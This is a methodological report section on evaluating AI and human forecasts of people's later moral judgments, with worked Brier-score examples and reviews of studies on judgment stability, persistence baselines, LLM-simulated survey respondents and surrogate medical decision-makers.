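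Some economists require b and c to add up to one, or fix b at one. Clements and Harvey show that these restricted versions of the equation can give different answers when forecasters use their information inefficiently. An overconfident AI is likely to do that, so the unrestricted equation is safer. Clements and Harvey also derive a version for the logarithmic score. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) compared two forecasts of whether the American economy was in recession, using a probit regression on their log-odds, which keeps the combined forecast between 0 and 1. The standard benchmark contributed nothing once the new model's forecasts were in the equation.

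A positive c may reflect only the coarseness of the persistence baseline, which here uses just whether someone agrees or disagrees. An AI that has read the original interviews may add information merely by distinguishing people who agree strongly from people who barely agree. A persistence forecast fitted to the full seven-point answer might remove this advantage. Researchers should give the baseline the best record of present opinion they have before crediting an AI with insight into how people reflect.

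An AI meant to replace asking people has to have the better score on its own, but c is the relevant number if a pollster will use the AI alongside interviews.

### Scoring only the people who changed their minds

One possible objection is that persistence wins on uninteresting cases. Most people don't change their minds, and predicting that they won't takes no understanding of moral thought. On this view, forecasts should be scored only on the 34 pairs in which someone did change.

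On these 34 pairs the AI does much better than persistence, with a Brier score of 0.336 against 0.689, which gives it a skill of +0.51. But scoring only the people who changed their judgment rewards a forecaster for always predicting change. A forecaster who is certain that everyone will reverse their judgment gets a perfect score of zero on these pairs, but scores 0.83 over all 200, far worse than one who says 0.5 every time.

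Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They note that economists who had correctly predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 received much attention and a reputation for superior foresight afterwards. In their simulation, one forecaster made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" added a large constant to every forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller among the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). This reversal occurs when outcomes are hard to predict. With strong enough evidence, the good forecaster has the smaller error even on the extreme cases, but changes of moral opinion are unlikely to be so predictable.

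Milder forms of selection have the same fault. Lerch and colleagues explain that a proper score becomes improper when its weight depends on the outcome. Suppose an evaluator keeps all 200 pairs but counts changes of mind ten times as heavily. A forecaster who believes that a participant has a 17% chance of changing then gets her best expected weighted Brier score by reporting 1.7/(1.7 + 0.83), or 67%. Reporting separate results for people who changed and people who didn't doesn't help either, because *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting the cases by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation.

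Researchers who care about change can instead select cases by facts known beforehand. They might score only people who described themselves as unsure, or only verdicts on which an earlier survey found that opinion was changing. They should specify these subsets in advance, because with enough subsets the AI will do well on one by chance. They can also select cases by the forecasts themselves, which Lerch and colleagues regard as unproblematic.

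In the invented data, the AI confidently predicted a change of mind in 38 pairs. It put the probability of agreement on reflection at 0.2 in 24 pairs where the person initially agreed, and at 0.9 in 14 where the person initially disagreed. People changed their judgment in 12 of the 38 pairs, or 32%, compared with 17% over the whole study. So the AI had picked out people who were nearly twice as likely as average to change their minds, but it had put their chances at 80 or 90%. These pairs account for two-thirds of its deficit against persistence.

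## Predicting slow judgments from fast ones: the Oxford and Ought study of 2018

The worked example used invented figures for how often people keep their views. A real test needs people's first answers, their answers after more thought, and a score for predictions of the later answers. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Ought, a research organisation that wanted to use machine learning to support deliberation. The questions were factual, not moral, and the algorithms long predate current language models, so the scores don't show what an AI system could achieve today. The study still matters for endorsement forecasts because a forecaster with access to every correct answer scored worse than one that always predicted 50%.

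Evans and colleagues wanted to predict careful judgments because they are expensive to collect. A student choosing a video lecture would like to know what someone thought of it after checking its sources, but a video site mostly has clicks and likes. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI assistants, whose users may reward a fluent answer before they experience its consequences. Evans and colleagues hoped to use many quick judgments and a few slow ones to train an algorithm to predict the slow ones. They chose factual questions for convenience. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides on the pilot study, Evans lists moral deliberation among the things that slow judgment can involve. Evans also explains that the target is a person's considered judgment rather than the truth because the researchers were ultimately interested in judgments that depend on preferences.

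### Three answers to every question

Participants gave probabilities as answers to two kinds of question. Estimation questions asked, for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and participants could not look anything up. For the other kind, participants judged statements by American politicians and journalists that professional fact-checkers had rated, and they could search the web.

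Participants had 15 seconds to make a fast judgment on an estimation question, then 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For a political statement, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The last answer is the slow judgment, so "slow" means at most about four minutes for estimation and eight for politics. Participants could stop sooner.

The estimation data contain 18,577 judgments by 619 users on 2,379 questions, and the political data contain 7,974 judgments by 594 users on 1,769 statements. The median user answered only five questions in each task. The researchers recruited the users through social media. The users were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities, so they were probably more willing than most people to revise an answer.

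The algorithms had to predict slow judgments in a held-out test set. Each algorithm's error was the average of (p − h)² over the test set, where p was its prediction and h was the participant's slow judgment.

Every participant had given fast, medium and slow answers, so Evans and colleagues simulated a data set that would be cheaper to collect by deleting some of the medium and slow answers from the training data, which they call masking. Under light masking, they deleted both the medium and slow answers for 60% of the person–question pairs and only the slow answer for another 30%, which left 10% complete. Under heavy masking, these figures were 90% and 7%, which left 3% complete. In every condition, they also deleted the test participant's medium answer to the test question and, 80% of the time, the fast answer too.

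### The results

| Forecaster | Estimation, unmasked | Estimation, light | Estimation, heavy | Politics, unmasked | Politics, light | Politics, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Linear neural network | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
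| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The top four rows are forms of collaborative filtering, which film sites use to predict one viewer's rating from the ratings of similar viewers. Hierarchical regression, a cruder method, pools everyone's answers to the same question and models how they change with time, but ignores the question's wording and who is answering. It had the best unmasked scores, 0.123 on political statements and 0.098 on estimation, which are 10% and 29% better than always predicting 50%. So the algorithms learned something from how other people had answered a question, but little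 or nothing about individuals.

Masking the slow judgments for 97% of the pairs did surprisingly little damage, as the best algorithm kept roughly two-thirds of its lead over a constant forecast of 50%. That supports the idea that fast judgments can stand in for slow ones, but the same result would be expected if the fast and slow answers were nearly the same. Differences of a few thousandths mean little, since the table has no standard errors and singular value decomposition did slightly better on estimation with heavy masking than with light.

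### A forecaster who knew all the answers

The Clairvoyant gave 100% to everything true and 0% to everything false, as if every participant would find the right answer and be certain of it. It was far worse than saying 50%. To see why, let r be the probability that a participant gives to the correct answer. The Clairvoyant's error is (1 − r)² and the constant forecast's error is (r − 0.5)². The difference is

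(1 − r)² − (r − 0.5)² = 0.75 − r

The Clairvoyant therefore wins only if participants put more than 75% on the correct answer on average. Its deficits of 0.105 and 0.078 imply that the average was about 65% for political statements and 67% for estimation. The participant's own Brier score on the facts is also (1 − r)². On political statements, volunteers with a search engine and up to eight minutes scored 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

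The Clairvoyant Mean also used knowledge of which statements were true, but scored better. It predicted the average response to true statements for each true statement, and the average response to false statements for each false one. It scored 0.112 on political statements, the best in the table, and 0.111 on estimation. Hierarchical regression beat it on estimation without access to the answers, presumably because other people's responses also show which questions people find hard.

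Knowing the correct answer is different from knowing what people will say after thinking, and this is at least as true of moral verdicts. Suppose an AI system is convinced, perhaps for excellent reasons, that factory farming is wrong, and predicts with certainty that each participant will agree after an hour with the arguments. If 60% agree, its Brier score is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 of a forecaster who says 50% every time. Lowering the forecast to 0.95 only improves the system's score to 0.36. With yes/no answers, as with the Clairvoyant, a forecast of certainty beats the constant 50% only if more than 75% of people give the answer the forecaster expects.

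Eight minutes is arguably too short to count as reflection, and people given long enough might converge on the truth. But to predict that they would, a forecaster needs evidence of how far people actually move towards the favoured answer under a particular process. The Clairvoyant Mean used evidence of this kind, along with an answer key. No one can give a moral forecaster an answer key, so if she assumes that people will reach the right verdict, she is predicting that they will come to agree with her.

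### Why 0.137 is not a Brier score

A constant forecast of 50% always has a Brier score of 0.25 when outcomes are yes or no. In the 2018 study, the outcome is instead a probability h that a participant stated, so the constant forecast scores (h − 0.5)², which is 0.25 if the participant is certain and zero if she says 50%. Its score of 0.137 therefore depends on how far participants' answers were from 50%, and the same forecast would have scored better with a more hesitant group.

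Suppose instead that each participant had to answer "true" or "false", and said "true" with the probability h she had stated. By the algebra of the propriety proof, a forecast p would then have an expected Brier score of (p − h)² + h(1 − h). On political statements, the extra term h(1 − h) averages 0.25 − 0.137 = 0.113. This raises the best algorithm's score from 0.123 to 0.236 and lowers its skill against a constant 50% from 0.10 to 0.06. On estimation, the skill falls from 0.29 to 0.16. People don't pick their answers at random like this, but the calculation shows that even the skill scores do not carry over to a study that records only whether someone endorses a verdict.

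### The missing baseline

The table has no row for the participant's own fast judgment, which is a serious gap because that judgment is the natural persistence baseline here. The researchers had deleted the participant's fast answer to the test question in four cases out of five, so the algorithms mostly predicted the slow judgment without it. We therefore can't tell from their scores whether the algorithms would add anything for someone who already had the fast answer.

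It is hard to guess what the missing row would have contained, but Evans's pilot, which used four time limits, gives some idea. Participants crossed from one side of 50% to the other in only 5 to 13% of cases between one limit and the next, which favours persistence, the forecast that repeats the first answer. Yet many participants began at exactly 50% and later moved towards 0 or 100%, and for them persistence is the same as a constant forecast of 50%. A fair persistence baseline would be a line, fitted to earlier data, that predicts the slow judgment from the fast one. Evans and colleagues drew such a line through their scatter plots but did not score it, though others could do so because the data are public.

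The pilot also suggests that extra time mostly moved people from "no idea" to an opinion and seldom reversed an opinion they already had. On political statements, squared error against the truth tended to rise with time, because confidence grew faster than accuracy. People who already hold a view on abortion or meat-eating don't start from "no idea", so a study of moral judgments would benefit from scoring initially undecided people separately.

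### What went wrong, and what it means for moral judgments

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their data set was unlikely to be a good testing ground, mainly because fast and slow judgments were too similar. Slow judgments were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They recommended tasks that need more thought and research, in which each bit of extra work improves the answer a little.

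Moral judgments may well have the same problem. *Just wrong?* recorded initial and revised judgments of several scenarios in a series of studies. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the share of people who called the act wrong moved by less than five percentage points, and in the other it fell by 11. *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, by Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, reached the conclusion in its title by having people choose between selfish and generous options in economic games, once quickly and once after deliberation. If reflection changes so little, a persistence forecast will be nearly unbeatable, and researchers will not be able to tell good forecasters from poor ones. But the share can stay stable while individuals move in opposite directions, so researchers need to compare each person's two answers before concluding that nothing changed.

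Some studies find that people's judgments shift in a common direction. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the share of utilitarian judgments fell from 52.9% under time pressure to 43.7% after deliberation, and to 37.0% after group discussion. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that a forced delay makes people more textualist, so they stick more closely to a rule's wording when they judge whether someone broke it. Such shifts give a forecaster something to predict, but they also require a tougher baseline, which adds the average shift from an earlier study to each person's first answer. Otherwise, an AI system could beat plain persistence just by predicting that people become less utilitarian with time, without predicting how individuals differ.

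The researchers also had trouble distinguishing real differences between users from noise. They ranked users by accuracy on a random half of the data, checked the ranking on the other half, and could not rule out that the best two-thirds were equally good. This is unsurprising given a median of five answers per person. The answers also carried little information, since people gave 95 to 100% on easy questions and 50 to 55% on hard ones.

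This flaw would be worse for moral forecasts than it was for factual ones, because researchers often want to claim that a system can predict what a particular person would think. Five verdicts per participant, the number in the worked example, are too few to support that claim. Researchers need many verdicts per person and an answer scale finer than yes or no. They should also have some participants answer twice without reflecting in between, because otherwise they may mistake ordinary inconsistency for a change of mind. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* repeated the same dilemmas after six to eight days. The split-half check is also worth copying, because forecasters can't use a person's strictness on half of the verdicts if it doesn't predict her strictness on the rest.

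Finally, each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn from their wording, and the language models that the researchers tried overfitted. Hierarchical regression could predict without the wording only because other people had already answered the same questions, so it could not make predictions about a verdict that nobody had yet judged. Modern language models already have enough knowledge to interpret a new verdict, so this flaw has eased more than the study's others. A test of these models should hold out whole verdicts and whole people, whereas the 2018 test set was a random sample whose users and questions also appeared in training.

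### Later attempts

Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, came closest to repeating the design with language models. They gave people 45 reasoning problems twice, first under time pressure with a riddle as a distraction, then with two minutes to think and write down their reasons. Each problem got 30 answers in each phase. Models of the GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 generation predicted the most common slow answer to each problem significantly better than a baseline that always named the most common answer overall. The models did about as well on fast answers as on slow ones, but their advantage appeared only on slow answers, which were more varied and so made the baseline less accurate. The strongest correlation in the data was between fast and slow answers, but the researchers left predicting one from the other to future work,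 so this study also lacks a persistence baseline.

In tests, language models have been rather bad at predicting whether an argument will change someone's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models' yes/no judgments of belief change with human labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, and even the best model, GPT-5.5, was wrong in more than 40% of cases. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so averaging several of them would probably not help much. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated a whole deliberating panel, and the models did not reproduce the real panel's changes of opinion either.

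Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, used an outcome much closer to an endorsement forecast. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly award a "delta" if their view changes. Two Llama 3.1 models read each discussion up to a random point and gave a probability that a delta would follow. On this yes/no outcome, the larger model had an ordinary Brier score of 0.312 and the smaller one 0.282. Rescaling the forecasts with a little data improved the scores to 0.238 and 0.236, better than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 50%. But skill relative to the base rate was still negative, at −0.030 and −0.022, which implies that the base rate scored about 0.231. Freeborn and colleagues did beat simple baselines once they combined the model's forecast with labels for the rhetorical strategies in the replies, such as conceding a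 point. Many of the opinions on the forum aren't moral ones, and a delta can mark a small qualification rather than a reversal. The models are also old by now, but anyone claiming that a newer model can predict changes of moral opinion should at least show that it beats the base rate's 0.231.

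## People's current views and their forecasts of their own later judgments

The 2018 study did not score the participant's own first answer, which is the obvious baseline for any endorsement forecast. How hard that baseline is to beat depends on how often people answer differently when asked again and how predictable those differences are. Psychologists measure how often answers differ by asking the same people the same moral question twice, with little happening in between.

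### How often people contradict their earlier moral judgments

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by sacrificing one. In the best-known dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway railway car is to push a large man off a footbridge. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", then answered again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names for the second round so that fewer people would remember the dilemmas.

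The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66, ranging from 0.55 to 0.74 across dilemmas. While 49% of ratings moved by at least one point, only 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals ranged from 8% in the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% in the one about someone who could divert poisonous gas towards a single worker. People who reversed moved 3.6 points on average, so most reversals were larger than a move from 5 to 3.

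Just under half the participants never reversed, a third reversed on one dilemma, and about a fifth reversed on two or more. Reversals were therefore too widespread for an evaluator to remove the problem by excluding a few careless people.

The changes also don't look much like the product of reflection. The researchers invited everyone back for a third round, a week after the second, and 241 people gave usable answers. People who had reversed a judgment once had nearly five times the odds of reversing it again, although one would expect a judgment changed by a good argument to last. A test of open-minded thinking did not predict who reversed. About 16% of participants said that they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for about 19% of the reversals. The researchers concede that such self-reports are weak evidence, but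 they agree with the other two checks.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two standard questionnaires about moral values. These dilemmas are contrived and deliberately hard, which might make judgments about them unusually unstable, as Rehren had expected.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how much longer they would live with the transplant and how many dependents they had. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared repeatedly in a different layout. The analysis of the larger of the two experiments covered 52 people, who saw each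 repeated pair up to 20 times.

Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of occasions on which a participant made her more frequent choice, so it can't fall below 50%. On three pairs of patients where nearly everybody agreed, stability averaged above 99% or very close to it. On three controversial pairs it was 86 to 88%, and some individuals were at 50%, which means they chose each patient equally often. The researchers also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and stability was lower for pairs that came out nearly equal on her own weights. Complexity doesn't seem to explain the lower stability on controversial pairs, because one of the uncontroversial pairs differed on just as many features. Choices that went against a participant's usual choice took longer, at 11 to 14 seconds on average compared with 9 or 10.

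A persistence baseline can allow for this by giving people who hesitated the first time a lower probability of repeating their answer.

### The noise ceiling

Unstable answers limit how accurately anyone can forecast them. Suppose a participant's outlook stays the same but her answers vary from day to day, so that she endorses a verdict with probability q each time she is asked. A forecaster who knows q will guess her more likely answer and be right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. This probability is the noise ceiling for this participant, and understanding her character better cannot raise it.

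Researchers cannot see q, but they can see how often two answers from the same person agree. If the two occasions are independent, that happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

The ceiling on forecast accuracy is usually higher than this retest agreement, though the two are often treated as the same. Retest agreement is a weighted average of q and 1 − q, so it can't exceed the larger of them. Someone who gives her usual answer 90% of the time agrees with herself 82% of the time, but a forecaster who always predicts her usual answer is right 90% of the time. Her earlier answer is a worse guide because it may have differed from her usual one.

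The Brier score gives a neater result. The best attainable expected score for this participant is q(1 − q), as in the propriety proof. Two of her answers disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is exactly twice as much. So across any group of people, if a share d of answers flip on retest for no lasting reason,

lowest attainable Brier score = d/2

Persistence scores d if the evaluator states it as a certainty. Stated as a probability of 1 − d that each person will repeat her answer, it scores d(1 − d). The highest skill that anyone can have against the properly stated version is therefore

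1 − (d/2) / (d(1 − d)) = 1 − 1/(2(1 − d))

which is always below one half.

Suppose that, on one verdict, 80 of 100 people give their usual answer 95% of the time and the other 20 do so 80% of the time. The share who change their answer on retest is then 0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.14, the same rate Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found.

| Forecaster | Correct guesses | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
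| Persistence, stated as certain | 86% | 0.140 |
| Persistence, stated as 86% | 86% | 0.120 |
| Knows everyone's exact chance | 92% | 0.070 |

The forecaster in the last row knows everything that can be known, yet its skill against persistence is only 0.42. A real system with a skill of 0.10 has therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over persistence, though a reader who assumed the maximum was 1 would think it nearly worthless.

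The highest attainable share of correct guesses also depends on how wavering is distributed across people. Suppose 72 people never waver and 28 answer as if by tossing a coin. Again 14% flip on retest, and again the lowest attainable Brier score is 0.070. But now no forecaster can expect more than 86% correct guesses, which persistence already achieves. Counting only correct guesses would show no room for improvement, although a forecaster who could identify the 28 waverers would give much better probabilities. This is another reason to collect probabilities rather than guesses.

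The kidney choices show the gap between the two ceilings in real data. People made their usual choice 86% of the time on a typical controversial pair, though this figure is slightly high because the usual choice is known only in hindsight. Allowing for how much individuals varied, two randomly chosen answers from the same person would have agreed only about 80% of the time. So the easiest way to strengthen a persistence baseline is to ask people twice before the forecast. Comparing their answers then separates those who probably won't change their minds from those who are wavering.

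All of this assumes that answers change between test and retest only because of noise. If participants remember their first answers and repeat them, the flip rate is too low and the ceiling looks too high. If some really changed their minds, the opposite happens. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which compares simulated survey respondents with people, treats human retest correlations as a lower bound on reliability for this reason. One of its benchmarks comes from a survey panel with two years between interviews, long enough for real change.

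The solution is to retest people twice, after a week and after six months. In the worked example of 200 pairs, 17% of judgments changed in six months. If 14% would have changed within a week anyway, there was hardly any lasting change to predict, and no forecaster could have avoided most of the AI's misses. If only 4% would have changed within a week, most of the changes were real, and a better forecaster might have predicted some of them.

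### Normalised accuracy

Researchers who simulate individuals with language models often report a ratio instead of a ceiling. They divide the model's accuracy by the rate at which participants reproduce their own answers, and call the result normalised accuracy. The best-known example is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since heavily revised), a study of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life and opinions. Participants then answered 150 core questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model read each interview transcript and tried to answer the questions as that participant would.

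Under an earlier title, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, the study's main claim was that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves. A Stanford project page lists that version as a working paper. The revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, and leads with the raw figures, which makes it possible to see what the ratio does to them:

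| Predictor | Accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the gap between commonest answer and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model given interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
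| Participant's own answer two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is the most useful because it shows that a rule that gives every American the same answer, using no information about individuals, is "75% as accurate as people themselves". The ratio is measured from zero accuracy, which no sensible predictor would have. The last column measures instead from the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. On that scale, giving the model the interview closes half of the gap to retest agreement, while giving it demographic facts such as age, race and party closes almost none of it.

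The ratio can also exceed 100%, since retest agreement is not a true ceiling, and it can rise because people are inconsistent. A model that scores 60% on people who agree with themselves 65% of the time has a ratio of 92%, the same as the fourth row. Nor can a single ratio show whether a model fails on the same people or the same topics each time. Park and colleagues also report correlations with the estimated random variation on both sides removed, which for questions with ordered answers is 0.74. A model that captured people's settled views completely would score 1, and by that standard this model accounts for a little over half of the variation between people.

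The simulations also had a narrower task than forecasting endorsement. They had to infer answers that participants gave at about the time of the interview, to questions the model had not seen them answer. Predicting that participants would repeat those answers two weeks later would have been right 79.5% of the time, so persistence beats every simulation in the table. Simulations are meant to answer questions that nobody has asked, so this isn't a criticism of the study. But a high normalised accuracy doesn't show whether a model can predict a change of mind. Also, only some of the survey's questions are moral ones.

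Most of the gain also seems possible to get without a language model that talks like the participant. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method, reached 72.6% using demographics and answers to the other survey questions, although they had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the target question. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues asked the language model for a probability for each possible answer and computed Brier skill against the base-rate baseline, which is the distribution of answers in the sample. A persistence baseline would be easy to add to the same comparison.

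### Simulated people in new situations

Interviews help a model less when the new question is unlike anything the person has discussed. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews did not improve predictions of what people did with real money in economic games. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a group at Columbia University gave its models even more information about each person, with little benefit. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), the researchers gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of test and survey answers from each of 1,784 people and compared its predictions with their responses to 164 new questions. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between a person and their "digital twin" was 0.197, against 0.145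 for the demographic version, so the full record carried a little information about individuals.

*HugAgent* (2025) comes closer to an endorsement forecast because it tests whether a model can predict how someone's opinion will respond to new circumstances. The researchers interviewed people about universal healthcare, public surveillance and housing density, all policy questions with a moral side. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), the study covered 54 people, and the best models identified 77.6% of their current beliefs but only 68.6% of their answers in new hypothetical situations. The participants themselves were 85.7% consistent over two weeks.

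On the healthcare questions, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether someone's view would change. When it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. An interview apparently shows which considerations someone cares about, but not how much pressure it would take to change her mind. GPT-4o is an old model and 54 people is a small sample, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a forecaster has to predict who will change to beat the persistence baseline, which assumes that no one will.

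Models can also be wrong about everyone in the same direction. Researchers in St Petersburg interviewed 645 people and had five models predict their scores on tests of personality, values and moral attitudes. The models overestimated people's kindness and honesty compared with the tests, and views on justice were among the harder things to predict, according to CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ* (2026). Averaging over a group doesn't cancel out shared errors like these. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), polls of digital twins built with Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the real polls by an average of 12 percentage points. A model that idealises people would presumably overestimate how many of them will reach the kinder moral verdict.

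### What people expect to think

Besides their present view, people can offer a forecast of their own. Three different statements are easy to run together here. Take a woman who is considering whether it is wrong to lie to a dying relative to spare her distress:

- "I think it is wrong." This is her current view, and persistence turns it into a forecast.
- "There is a 75% chance that I'll still say it is wrong in six months." This is a self-forecast, and an evaluator can score it like anyone else's.
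- "If I really thought it through, I would conclude that it is wrong." This is a claim about a process that may never take place.

The third statement is often closest to what philosophers care about, but nobody can score it unless she does the reflecting she has in mind. It may also express an aspiration, or a suspicion that she hasn't thought carefully enough about her present view. A study that asks people what they *would* think on reflection and then grades an AI system against their answers measures how well the system predicts what people believe they would think.

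A reasonable person's confidence in a moral verdict can differ from the probability she assigns to giving the same verdict later. Suppose she is 60% confident that a particular lie is wrong. If she expects to hear nothing new in the next six months, she should be nearly certain that she will still answer "wrong", because she will still lean that way. If she instead expects six months of reflection to settle the matter, she should put the chance at 60%. An evaluator therefore can't use "How confident are you?" as a substitute for "How likely are you to give the same answer?"

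The best-known evidence on self-forecasts suggests that people expect to change too little. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported, so 30-year-olds, for instance, predicted less change than 40-year-olds remembered. What participants would pay for concerts showed the same pattern. They would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

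The study compares predictions with memories, so if 40-year-olds exaggerate how different they used to be, the gap will appear even when the 30-year-olds are right. For personality, the researchers could check the size of the remembered changes against a survey that had tested the same people about ten years apart. They had no such check for values, which are the part relevant to this report. People of different ages also belong to different generations, and one generation may have lived through more change than the next.

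A further problem would remain even if everyone's memory were perfect. Suppose that over ten years the importance each person attaches to tradition is equally likely to rise or fall by one point. The best single prediction is no change, which has a squared error of 1. Predicting a rise gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. So people who make the best possible prediction will look as if they believe they have stopped changing, even though all of them will change. To establish an illusion, researchers would have to ask people for probabilities, such as the chance that their rating will differ by at least a point. In this example, someone who answers "5%" is mistaken, because a change of one point is certain.

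The study is therefore decent evidence that people's best guess about their future values is close to their present ones, and weaker evidence that they are overconfident. Such self-forecasts would add little to a persistence baseline. Overconfidence alone would not worsen scores much either. If 14% of people reverse their answer and everyone forecasts a 97% chance of repeating it, the average Brier score is 0.132, compared with 0.120 for a persistence baseline that assigns everyone an 86% chance.

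Self-forecasts could still be valuable if people know which of their judgments are shaky. The kidney study gives mixed evidence on this. In the larger experiment, a confirmation window followed every choice, and participants went back to change their answer on the repeated pairs less than 2% of the time, though around 13% of their choices on the controversial pairs went against their own usual choice. They evidently did not feel that they were making a mistake. But they took longer over the choices that went against their usual one, so they had some sense of difficulty, and asking them directly how likely they were to answer differently next week might have brought it out. Adding that question to a study would take participants a few seconds per verdict. If an AI system can't forecast people's later judgments more accurately than their own answers do, there is no basis for claiming that it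 knows those judgments better than they do.

### Who best predicts a patient's later choices

Medicine has the longest record of comparing several predictors of the same person's later answers. When patients are too ill to speak for themselves, someone else must judge whether they would want to be resuscitated or fed through a tube. The possible predictors are the patient's own earlier statement, a relative's judgment, the judgment of a doctor who knows the patient, and the choice that most patients make.

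Renate Houts and colleagues compared ways of predicting older patients' treatment choices in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time: The Majority Rules* (2002). Patients said which treatments they would want in various hypothetical states of health and answered again in later interviews. Their physicians, along with relatives and other people the patients had chosen to decide for them, predicted their answers. Predictions that assigned every patient the most common choice did about as well as those of people who knew the patient personally.

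Relatives are poor at predicting patients' choices. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed their wishes with them beforehand. A surrogate with this accuracy who was certain of every prediction would have a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If she gave each prediction a 68% chance of being right, she would score 0.218, so knowing the patient well helps her score little unless she also has a realistic idea of how often she is wrong.

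Part of the 32% must be noise in the patients' own answers, which is another reason to interview patients twice. In most of this literature, surrogates predict what patients say now. Houts and colleagues instead followed patients over time, and a test of endorsement forecasts has to follow people over time too.

Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) have proposed using language models trained on a patient's own writings and past decisions for this task. The medical contests suggest testing such a system on answers that patients give months later, and comparing it with baselines that include the patient's last recorded choice and the most common choice. It should do more than outperform relatives, even though it might replace them.

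These choices concern one's own care, unlike moral verdicts. A man may refuse a ventilator for himself without thinking it wrong for others to accept one. His choice may also change because his health does. For example, someone who has never needed a wheelchair may think life in one would be unbearable, then find it tolerable after coming to need one. Most people go through no comparable change that would alter their views on lying or capital punishment, so persistence may well be a stronger baseline for moral verdicts than for medical choices.

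## Majority opinion: predicting moral ratings and survey answers

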